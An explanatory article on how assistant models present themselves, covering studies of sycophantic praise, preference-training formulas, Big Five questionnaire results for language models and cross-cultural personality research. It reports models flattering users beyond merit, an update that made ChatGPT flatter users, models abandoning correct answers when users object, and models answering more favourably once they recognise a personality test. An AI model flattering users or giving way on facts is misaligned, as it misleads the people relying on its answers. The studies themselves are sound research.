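# Whose idea of a good impression assistant models learn to project

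## Self-presentation and how assistant models are trained

Assistant models are large language models that companies have trained to hold a conversation and carry out requests. Two of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each has a default manner, which is how it comes across without instructions on how to behave. In most products it tends to be calm, warm and eager to help. People in different parts of the world admire different traits and follow different rules about praise and modesty, so a manner that pleases people in one place can annoy people in another. Researchers have only partly worked out whose idea of a good impression the models have learned, and at what point in their training.

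*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures when praise goes beyond what the occasion calls for. In one case, an engineer persona correctly answered a simple arithmetic problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied "Great work!" and added that an engineer would likely appreciate such straightforward arithmetic. The researchers counted similar praise as fair when the persona was five years old. A therapist persona offered one thin sentence on the morality of being a physician ("being there seems better than walking away") and was told it was "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally".

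The method scores the praise in each sentence of a reply, then estimates how much praise the user has earned, based on the quality of the contribution and what a similar user could normally manage. Any praise above that estimate counts as excess. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies, 15% of GPT-5.4's, 29% of Qwen3 30B's and 32% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Praise only weakly reflected merit. Users in the most deserving tenth of GPT-5.4's cases had earned nearly 200 times as much praise as those in the least deserving tenth, but received only about four times as much.

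Two of the researchers, who work at American universities, judged which praise was excessive by labelling 1,000 replies, and two veteran American schoolteachers provided an independent check. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at 0.45. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that praise norms vary by culture, and they built the thresholds so that others could refit them to different judges.

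If an assistant says "Great work!" about a trivial sum, a reader who gives compliments daily may take it as ordinary kindness, while one from a place where compliments are rarer may find it excessive or insincere, since praise that anyone can get for anything carries no information. CARLA's *Annotated Bibliography on Compliments in Japanese* summarises a 1985 interview study by Barnlund and Araki in which Americans reported having last paid a compliment 1.6 days earlier and Japanese participants 13 days earlier. The study included only 56 people and is four decades old. How excited the reply sounds also matters. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* reviews research finding that East Asian settings tend to prize calm feelings and Latin American settings excited ones.

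People do not necessarily apply their cultural norms to software. *CompanionSim* (2026) showed companion-like AI behaviour to people in four countries and found no significant difference between countries in how people reacted, although their baseline ratings of the AI differed a good deal. Cultural differences are a reason to expect different reactions to an assistant, but those reactions still need to be measured.

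OpenAI ran into the problem on a large scale in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

### What a personality score describes

Self-presentation is what a speaker says and does that shapes the impression others form of them. The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the classic account in 1956, writing about people, who usually care how they come across. The term is still useful for language models, because a reply like "Great work!" shapes the reader's impression of the model whether or not a motive lies behind it.

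Researchers mostly describe an assistant model's manner using the Big Five, the most used model of human personality. Its five broad traits are extraversion (outgoing and energetic), agreeableness (kind and cooperative), conscientiousness (careful and organised), openness (curious and imaginative) and neuroticism (quick to worry or take offence). Low neuroticism is also called emotional stability. The usual test is a questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable". The score for each trait is the average of its ratings.

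A well-known weakness of questionnaires like these is socially desirable responding, in which people answer questions about themselves in the way that looks best instead of the most accurate way. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided it into impression management, which is aimed at an audience, and self-deception, in which the respondent believes the flattering answer. Language models also tend to describe themselves flatteringly, but neither of Paulhus's explanations applies easily to them, since both assume a respondent with a self-image to protect.

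A model's score on a personality questionnaire describes its answers and does not reveal an inner personality. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) define a trait in a model as a systematic pattern of responses and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. They also have practical reasons for caution. Some models agree with both a statement and its opposite. Small changes in wording or option order can change the results, and a model's training text may have included the published questionnaire.

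A personality score can be a poor guide to a model's other behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 assistant models questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology: a card gamble, a test of biased associations, factual questions with confidence ratings, and moral dilemmas in which a user voices a contrary opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans, where chance would give 50%. Instructing a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score but left its tendency to give way to the user essentially unchanged. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time, so the gap between scores and behaviour may narrow in bigger models.

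### From web text to an assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has helped build several open models, describes the standard order of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made by training Llama 3.1 further, answered the question in two sentences and stopped.

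The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good replies, and the model learns to predict the replies token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models, including GPT-4o. An older assistant's manner can therefore pass to a newer one before anyone has rated the newer one's answers.

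Preference data record which of two or more answers a rater judged better. In one of Lambert's illustrations, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible reply begins "You'll be fine", then advises the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins "That sounds really stressful, and it's a normal reaction" before giving the advice. A rater who picks the second has favoured warmth, perhaps without noticing, and nobody has had to write a rule that warmth is good.

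Raters cannot read every answer a model produces in training, so developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the assistant adapted to output a single number for any answer. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert, a practitioner generalising from experience, credits this stage with the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers we now expect from language models". This is a strong claim, since the assistant has already learned a lot by this point.

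Current training recipes have more parts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a "midtraining" stage and an extension to long texts between pretraining and training on example answers. Many developers also run reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, where the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Several recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, go through a final stage in which a single model learns from a group of specialist models. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the preference pairs, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which solves the same mathematical problem in fewer steps.

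### How ratings change the odds of a reply

Two formulas describe the core of the process. The first turns choices into scores. It goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives it in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is 1 point higher, and 88% when A's is 2 points higher. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73% of raters pick the warm reply to the panicking speaker, its reward ends up about 1 point higher than the other reply's.

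The second formula says where reinforcement learning would arrive if it worked perfectly. Developers do not let the assistant chase reward freely, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want and a model can score well on it with bad answers. So they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, which appears in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) and which, with β for the strength of the push, reads:

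new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, all the probabilities shrink or grow together until they add up to one. The derivation is short. Write p for the new probabilities, p₀ for the old ones and τ for the weight of the penalty. For a given prompt, training maximises the sum over all answers of p × r − τ × p × ln(p/p₀). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which requires r − τ × ln(p/p₀) to be the same for every answer. Solving for p gives p₀ × exp(r/τ) times a constant, and β is 1/τ. (Lambert's book uses β for the penalty weight itself, so there a large β means staying close to the start.)

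The base model enters this second formula directly, as a factor. Strictly, the starting point is usually a pretrained model that has already learned from example answers, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, so "base probability" carries the effects of both earlier stages. Putting the two formulas together makes the division of labour plain. The first implies that the raters' odds in favour of A over B equal exp(r_A − r_B). Substituting that into the second gives:

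new odds of A over B = old odds × (raters' odds)^β

In a hypothetical case, a warm reply and a blunt reply are the only two possible, and 73% of raters prefer the warm one.

| Warm replies from the starting model | After tuning with β = 1 | After tuning with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |

The same raters and settings produce very different assistants depending on what the model tended to write before anyone rated it, so an account of a model's manner that mentions only the raters is incomplete. Further rounds of training do not remove the starting model's influence. If each round begins where the last one ended, the exponents add and the original probabilities remain as a factor. Strong enough training toward the raters' preferences can still overwhelm those probabilities, as the right-hand column suggests, and real training only approximates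 the formula.

### When models do the rating

Much preference data now comes from models rather than people. A model may write the answers, choose between them, or both. In experiments reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a judge model directly supplied the reward during reinforcement learning on about 117,000 prompts.

Olmo 3 shows how a model can pick up a habit from preference data. Blank, Ying and colleagues examined its data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B had written every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 had chosen the preferred and rejected answers from the output of 23 open models. The researchers then measured how often a model that has answered a factual question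 correctly switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% before the preference stage to 32% after it.

Yet the data contained no examples of caving. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations of more than one turn, and the few in which a user corrected a fact showed no caving. The effect came from the contrast between the two models that wrote the answers. When one model writes all the winning answers and another all the losing ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. Anything the first model does more than the second therefore earns reward, even if the pairs contain no examples of it. Qwen3-32B caved 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Trained only on pairs in which Qwen3-32B's answers won, the model caved 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that Qwen3-0.6B's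 answers won, the rate fell to 0.6%. The pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half of the full dataset's effect, probably because a mixture of writers dilutes any one model's habits.

Blank and colleagues did not test whether an enthusiastic tone spreads in the same way as caving, but nothing in the mechanism is specific to caving. A developer could adopt another company's idea of good manners without anyone having judged those manners good.

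### Manner, standard and origin

When an assistant says "Great work!", three easily confused questions need separate evidence: whether the tone is cheerful, whether that cheerfulness is characteristically American, and whether American raters caused it.

Questionnaires give some evidence of the manner models have, but counts of what models actually write to users give better evidence. Finding out which standard that manner meets takes data on people from more than one public, because a trait that Americans like may be one that nearly everybody likes. A close match with one country's taste also cannot show which stage of training produced the manner, since web text, example answers, raters and other models could each have produced the match. It is more informative to compare the same model before and after a stage or, better, to rerun the stage with one ingredient changed, as Blank and colleagues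 did when they swapped the labels.

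## The favourable profile that models show on personality tests

On Big Five questionnaires, most assistant models tend to score high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and low on neuroticism. How flattering the results look depends partly on how the researcher asks the questions, and calling them "favourable" depends on someone's judgement about which answers look good.

### Scores that shift when the questions come in batches

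Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, ran an experiment that many later studies cite. They gave models a questionnaire of 100 statements to rate from 1 to 5, and varied the number shown at once from one to 20. Each batch went into a fresh session, so the model could not see earlier batches or its answers to them. If the answers depended only on each statement's content, batch size would make no difference.

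GPT-4's scores changed a lot when it was given 20 questions at a time instead of one. Extraversion rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02, after both had started close to the middle of the scale. Openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by 0.77 to 0.96 points. To show how large these shifts were, the researchers divided each one by the standard deviation among people, a measure of how far people typically differ from the average. Extraversion had moved by 0.89 human standard deviations, neuroticism by 1.11, and the five traits by 1.20 on average.

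In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers, Salecha compared this to talking to an average person who after five questions is suddenly "in the 90th percentile for extroversion". The published effect is a little smaller, though still very large for a change in layout. GPT-4 needed 20 questions to shift by 0.89 standard deviations, which would take an average person to about the 81st percentile.

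Other models shifted less. Between one question and ten, scores shifted by 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2. Within each family, the larger or newer model shifted more. These models are all old now, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the design still shows why two studies of the same model can report different personalities.

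The researchers think the models recognise the test. Shown five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that this was a personality survey, its answers shifted even on a single question, by about as much as they did with five questions at once. The single-question result is more persuasive because asking several questions together changes other things too, such as letting the model's first ratings influence its later ones.

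Another possible explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. To test it, Salecha and colleagues reworded the questionnaire so that agreeing with any item lowered the score on its trait. GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. A model that simply agreed with every item would have looked worse on four of the five traits, so acquiescence cannot explain the whole shift, although wording evidently accounts for a lot of it. Paraphrasing the questions and shuffling their order changed little, which is evidence against memorised answers.

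This evidence doesn't show where in training the habit arises. In the Stanford HAI interview, Eichstaedt pointed to the training data and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Salecha suspected the choice of datasets, but their experiment tested neither idea.

### Asking models to make a good impression

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measures how far a model's answers move when the prompt asks it to make a good impression. The study tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

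They first generated 50 synthetic personas. Each was a short description in plain English of five trait levels, drawn at random but with the correlations between traits that are found in people. Every model answered 60 statements as each persona, on a scale from 1 to 7, under two instructions. The honest instruction asked the model to present the respondent as they really are, and the fake-good instruction asked it to show the respondent "in the best possible light". The persona and the statements stayed the same, so the instruction is the obvious cause of any systematic difference in the answers.

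Averaging the ratings would treat all statements as equally informative. Okada and colleagues used item response theory instead, a statistical approach that also underlies tests such as the SAT. It gives each persona a hidden level θ on each trait, called a latent score, and gives each statement its own parameters. The chance of a rating of k or higher is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × θ − c_k)))

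where a says how strongly answers to that statement depend on the trait, and c_k is the threshold for reaching rating k. For a statement such as "Don't talk a lot", which counts against extraversion, a is negative. Fitting the answers of all nine models together, under both instructions, puts the latent scores on one common scale.

The effect of the instruction on one trait is then a simple calculation. For each persona i, take the difference, and compare the average difference with how much the differences vary:

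Δ_i = θ_i (fake-good) − θ_i (honest)

d_z = mean of Δ_i / standard deviation of Δ_i

For neuroticism the researchers flip the sign, so that a positive number always means a move towards the end they count as desirable.

The statistic d_z divides the average shift by how much the shift varies across personas. Suppose four personas shift by 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The average shift is 1 and d_z is about 6. If they shift by 0, 0, 2 and 2, the average is still 1, but d_z is only 0.87. A large d_z therefore means that the shift is consistent across personas, not necessarily that it is large. These numbers also aren't comparable with those of Salecha and colleagues, who divided by the spread among people.

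The fake-good instruction moved scores towards the desirable end in all 45 combinations of nine models and five traits, and every shift was statistically significant at the 1% level. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts as similar in size to those in a 2023 meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues of people told to fake, though the human studies used a mixture of tests and scoring methods.

When asked to impress, all nine models portrayed someone kinder, more organised, more curious, more outgoing and less anxious. They were following an instruction, so this is weak evidence of how they present themselves by default.

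### Why matched pairs reduce the distortion

Psychologists counter faking on questionnaires by making respondents choose between statements. Okada and colleagues arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair concern different traits but sound about equally good, and the respondent says which is the more accurate description and by how much. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", which both have the top desirability rating of 9. Respondents can't make themselves look better by favouring one of these, but they can still say honestly which is more accurate.

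The algebra also shows that pairing statements of similar desirability removes most of the effect of the pressure to impress. In the scoring model, each statement has a utility μ for the respondent, which depends on the trait, and the answer depends on (μ_right − μ_left) / √2. Suppose the pressure to impress adds λ × s to a statement's utility, where s is the statement's desirability and λ is the strength of the pressure. The comparison then gains λ × (s_right − s_left) / √2. This added term is close to zero because the desirability gap within a pair averaged 0.03 points on the nine-point scale and never exceeded 0.18. A single rating involves no subtraction, so the whole of λ × s goes into the answer.

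In the paired format, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. An uninformative test could also produce this result, for instance by pulling every persona's scores to the middle, so the researchers also compared the latent scores with the trait levels they had assigned. The match was weaker in the paired format, but most correlations stayed at 0.5 or above. Some of that loss may come from scoring 30 answers instead of 60. A few models still shifted noticeably with matched pairs.

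### Who decided what looks good

Okada and colleagues count higher extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower neuroticism, as desirable for every respondent. This choice does not create their finding, because the extraversion figures would have been negative if the models had become less outgoing in order to impress. But outgoing answers are *socially* desirable only in a society where people admire them, and Okada and colleagues assume that people do.

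The desirability ratings used to form the pairs came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each rated every statement 30 times for how desirable it is in an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. As a check, the researchers had both models rate 100 English adjectives for which Britz and colleagues had published human ratings in 2023, and the models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95. This is good evidence that the models can reproduce how people rate English trait words, but the check didn't test whether people in Jakarta or Lagos would rate the statements the same way.

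The individual ratings are revealing on extraversion:

| Statement | Counts for or against extraversion | Desirability (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Make friends easily | For | 8.07 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | For | 6.65 |
| Am the life of the party | For | 6.47 |
| Don't talk a lot | Against | 4.98 |
| Keep in the background | Against | 4.70 |
| Avoid contacts with others | Against | 2.17 |

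Five is neutral, so even these two raters consider being quiet nearly harmless, though they mark down avoiding people. Extraversion would therefore look very desirable on a questionnaire with many items about friendliness, but like a matter of taste on one with many items about parties.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also took the test, and its pairs are balanced by the models' own ratings. This helps stop them from faking, but it makes the test a circular way to find out whether anybody else shares the models' idea of a good impression. Okada and colleagues warn that such ratings may reflect "rater-specific or majoritarian norms" and recommend collecting new ones for each language and culture.

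Salecha and colleagues took their human standard deviations from a 2021 study by Hughes and colleagues of the Big Five across socioeconomic groups, and do not say where the people in that study lived. Standard deviations from another population would change the size of GPT-4's shift but not its direction, because they only set the unit. The direction came from the view that neuroticism is culturally devalued and people admire the other four traits, or in Salecha's words to Stanford HAI, "what we as a society value". The article does not specify which society. Okada and colleagues likewise give no countries for the faking studies they use as a benchmark.

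Neither study compares a model with the preferences of any specific population. Both show models moving towards a standard that the researchers consider obvious. That standard could be American, Western or nearly universal, and the results would look the same in each case.

### Base models and assistants

If training after pretraining produces the flattering profile, base models should lack it. Han and colleagues compared six base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families with their assistant versions. The largest had 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three prompts and three randomness settings.

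The assistant versions scored higher than the base models on openness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly. These results come from a regression that uses a model's trait scores to predict whether it is a base model or an assistant. Each additional standard deviation of openness multiplied the odds that a model was an assistant by about 4.4, and each additional standard deviation of agreeableness multiplied them by about 2.1. Each additional standard deviation of neuroticism cut the odds by about 70%.

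These coefficients don't measure distance, although the paper restates them that way when it says assistants score about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness. Their directions are therefore more reliable than their sizes. Each coefficient also holds the other traits fixed, so "no change in extraversion" means no change beyond what the other scores already predict. Comparing only the two endpoints can also miss changes in between, such as a fall in extraversion at one stage of training.

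In a much larger study, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found a similar main result. They gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Where they could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, the tuned version had shifted towards the socially desirable traits.

Assistants also give steadier answers than base models. In the study by Han and colleagues, variability on the Big Five fell by 40% from base to assistant, and the drop was significant for every trait except agreeableness. A base model that answers partly at random will average near the middle of the scale, so some of the apparent growth in personality may come from the model learning to answer questionnaires properly. But randomness alone would not explain why the assistants' answers are at the flattering end.

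### Self-descriptions and what models do

A flattering self-description would matter more if it predicted how models treat users, but the tasks that Han and colleagues set gave little sign that it does. Associations between traits and behaviour on the tasks ran in the same direction as in humans most often for agreeableness (62%) and least often for neuroticism (45%), and no trait matched reliably more often than chance.

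One objection to giving models Big Five tests is that the Big Five wasn't designed to describe software. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily. The answers from 25 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, grouped into five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people from English-speaking countries rated a sample of them on the same five qualities.

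Models' self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at 0.09 on average. Given how consistent the ratings were, a perfect questionnaire could have reached between 0.55 and 0.78. Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40. Guardedness is the most informative failure, because the raters judged it most consistently and the correlation was still slightly negative, at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. So borrowing human traits does not fully explain the gap.

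Contreras also had three models rate the replies. On responsiveness, roughly the quality of being a good assistant, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human raters'. This result comes from 25 models and a single uncorrected test (p = 0.04), so it could easily be a fluke. If it holds up, the models describing themselves and the models judging them have a common idea of good assistance that people only partly share.

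Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*. They found that the profiles eight open models showed on questionnaires differed from those in the models' answers to real users' queries.

### Which traits hold up

Much of what looks like personality in a single model is an answering habit. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two with a simple device. Good questionnaires include items that point in opposite directions. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism and "I keep my cool" counts against it. A worrier agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent who likes high numbers agrees with both. Writing F for the average answer to items of the first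 kind, R for the average answer to items of the second, and taking 3 as the midpoint of the scale:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

answering habit = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to everything gets a trait score of 3, which is neutral, and a habit score of 1. On a test with only the first kind of item, the same model would score 4 and look neurotic. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested did give the same number to all 300 items. Answering habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between the 56 models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation among 20,993 people.

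Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and that four of the five traits were so strongly correlated (0.92 or more) that they were effectively one trait. A ranking of assistants by personality therefore mostly reflects noise and habit. The profile that the models share may still be informative, and slight differences in agreeableness between them hardly affect it.

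Meyer and colleagues found that models' trait scores were close to the midpoint, which seems to contradict the favourable profile. But they presented each item in a fresh session, theFIXED condition in which GPT-4 had looked average in 2024, and 46 of their 56 models were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters. These two facts probably explain a good part of the disagreement. Settling it would require testing the same models both with each item in a fresh session and with many items in one session.

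Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, gave three OpenAI models the 44-item Big Five Inventory 20 times each and set the averages beside published human data:

| Trait (scale of 1 to 5) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
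| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

All three models score more than one human standard deviation below the average person on neuroticism. On extraversion, GPT-4o and GPT-5 score at the human average. Yet GPT-5 is one of the models that reliably became more outgoing when Okada and colleagues asked for the best possible impression. It seems that GPT-5 can produce a high extraversion score when asked to, but does not do so by default on this questionnaire.

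A model's personality scores depend on which questionnaire is used. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores from 0 to 100 for the same models on two standard Big Five tests. One model scored 47.5 for extraversion on the first test and 66.7 on the second, which would make it slightly reserved on one and clearly outgoing on the other. Its neuroticism scores were 45.0 and 38.5. A second model went from 57.5 to 74.0 on extraversion and from 42.5 to 30.6 on neuroticism. The paper also reports scores based on the models' open-ended answers and on their internal activations. Across all four methods, neuroticism stayed below 50 for both models, while extraversion scores fell on both sides of 50.

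The main exception comes from the newest set of models. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4, the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older test of yes-or-no questions, and found high neuroticism in almost all of them. Two features of the study weaken this finding. The prompt, in Russian, began by telling the model that it was a human filling in a questionnaire, and many models explained afterwards that they had simulated a plausible person. Also, yes is the neurotic answer to the neuroticism questions, so a model that tends to say yes whatever the question will score high on neuroticism.

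Of the 22 models, 18 also had raised scores on the test's Lie Scale, which detects people who claim to be implausibly virtuous. The models were apparently portraying a good person who worries a lot. So models regularly show low neuroticism when they answer as themselves, but a prompt that assigns them another identity can remove it.

Given that limit, low neuroticism is the most consistent part of the profile. High openness and agreeableness are nearly as consistent. GPT-4 scored higher on both when it received the questions in batches, assistants differ from base models on both, and all three OpenAI models score above the human average on both. High conscientiousness is less certain because the comparison of base models with assistants found no significant change in it.

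The evidence is most divided on extraversion. Fedorinina and colleagues counted 12 introverts and 10 extroverts among their 22 models. One likely reason is that the trait combines friendliness, which is useful in an assistant, with a taste for crowds and parties, which has little to do with answering questions.

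## Which traits and emotions make a good impression in different cultures

Researchers who test language models usually assume that being outgoing, kind, organised, curious and calm makes a good impression. Psychologists have been collecting evidence for decades on whether people everywhere agree. Much of it is hard to use, because it is easy to confuse how outgoing people in a country are, how outgoing they say they are, and how much they admire outgoing people.

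The traits people have, admire and show to others can differ. A shy person may admire confident people, for example, and a confident person may have learned to sound humble. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), discuss an odd result from a 1997 study by Peng, Nisbett and Wong. Chinese Singaporeans were more likely than Americans to say they valued "choosing own goals", and Americans were more likely to say they valued "humility". Read as descriptions of the two societies, these answers would suggest that Americans are the humbler group. One explanation is that people value what they feel they lack.

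### How people in 56 nations describe themselves

Schmitt, Allik and colleagues (2007), in *The Geographic Distribution of Big Five Personality Traits*, gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to 17,837 people in 56 nations. They report the differences between nations as η² (eta squared), the share of all the variation in scores that goes with a person's nation:

| Trait | Share of variation between nations | Highest averages | Lowest averages |
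|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3% | Serbia, Croatia | Bangladesh, France |
| Agreeableness | 9% | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Jordan | Japan, Lithuania |
| Conscientiousness | 9% | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia | Japan, South Korea |
| Neuroticism | 5% | Japan, Argentina | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Slovenia |
| Openness | 7% | Chile, Belgium | Japan, Hong Kong |

If scores follow a bell curve, a 3% share means that the average extraversion scores of two randomly chosen nations would typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, while two people from the same nation would typically differ by about 1.1. Knowing someone's nationality therefore helps little in guessing how outgoing they will say they are.

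East Asia still had the lowest scores of any region on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and the highest on neuroticism, which is the unflattering end of all five traits. Schmitt and colleagues found the conscientiousness result counterintuitive, since few people think of the Japanese or Koreans as unwilling to work hard. Across nations, conscientiousness scores also tended to fall as income rose. The correlation was −0.21, which could be chance, but it was −0.68 on another Big Five test, the NEO-PI-R.

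Some of the national scores are probably wrong. France scored near the bottom for extraversion based on 136 college students, though earlier surveys had put the French near the middle. In the 27 nations that also had NEO-PI-R scores, national averages on that test and the Big Five Inventory correlated at only 0.44 for extraversion, 0.27 for openness and 0.22 for agreeableness. Part of the mismatch came from people who agree with any statement, because eight of the ten openness items on the Big Five Inventory are scored in the same direction. Correcting for that habit raised the openness correlation to 0.40. Japan's high neuroticism is a more reliable finding because it appeared on three different tests. A ranking of nations by personality doesn't deserve much trust, but the consistently unflattering East Asian answers still need an explanation.

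### Rating yourself against your neighbours

People judge themselves against those around them, which Heine and colleagues call the reference-group effect. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels tall where the average man is 5 feet 8, and a man of 5 feet 11 feels short where the average is 6 feet. If a questionnaire asked both men whether they were tall, the shorter man would say yes and the taller man would say no. Heine and colleagues think the problem is at least as serious for traits such as independence, which nobody can check with a physical measurement.

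Most cultural psychologists believed that North Americans are more individualist (they put personal goals first) and East Asians more collectivist (they put the group's goals first). Yet of 76 comparisons that Heine and colleagues found in published questionnaire studies, 42 fit this pattern and 34 showed the opposite, which is no better than chance. They then asked 14 scholars of Japan at North American universities, none of them psychologists, whether each of 23 statements from a standard questionnaire was more typical of Japanese people or of North Americans. Most gave the expected answer on all 23 statements, and on 16 they were practically unanimous.

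The scholars had spent an average of 24 years in Japan, but they could still share a stereotype. So Heine and colleagues ran an experiment with 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone rated themselves three times: with no comparison group, compared with most Japanese people, and compared with most North Americans. Changing the comparison group widened the expected gap between the Canadians and the Japanese. This isn't conclusive either, because asking a Canadian to compare herself with "most Japanese" invites her to use whatever stereotype she holds. A third study, which avoids that problem, found that people of different cultural backgrounds within one country differed more in collectivism than people from different countries did. People within one country presumably compare themselves with much the same neighbours.

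A little algebra shows what the effect could do to national averages. Suppose a person's true level of a trait is m + d, where m is how far the nation's average lies above or below the world's, and d is how far the person differs from the nation. Suppose people also mark themselves down for having impressive neighbours, with a weight w:

self-rating = m + d − w × m

Personal differences cancel out across a nation, so its average self-rating is (1 − w) × m. If w is 0, average self-ratings match the true averages. If w is 0.5, every gap between nations shrinks by half, and if w is 1, all nations score the same. Although two individuals can swap places, as the tall man and the short man did, nations can do so only if w is above 1 or something else affects the ratings.

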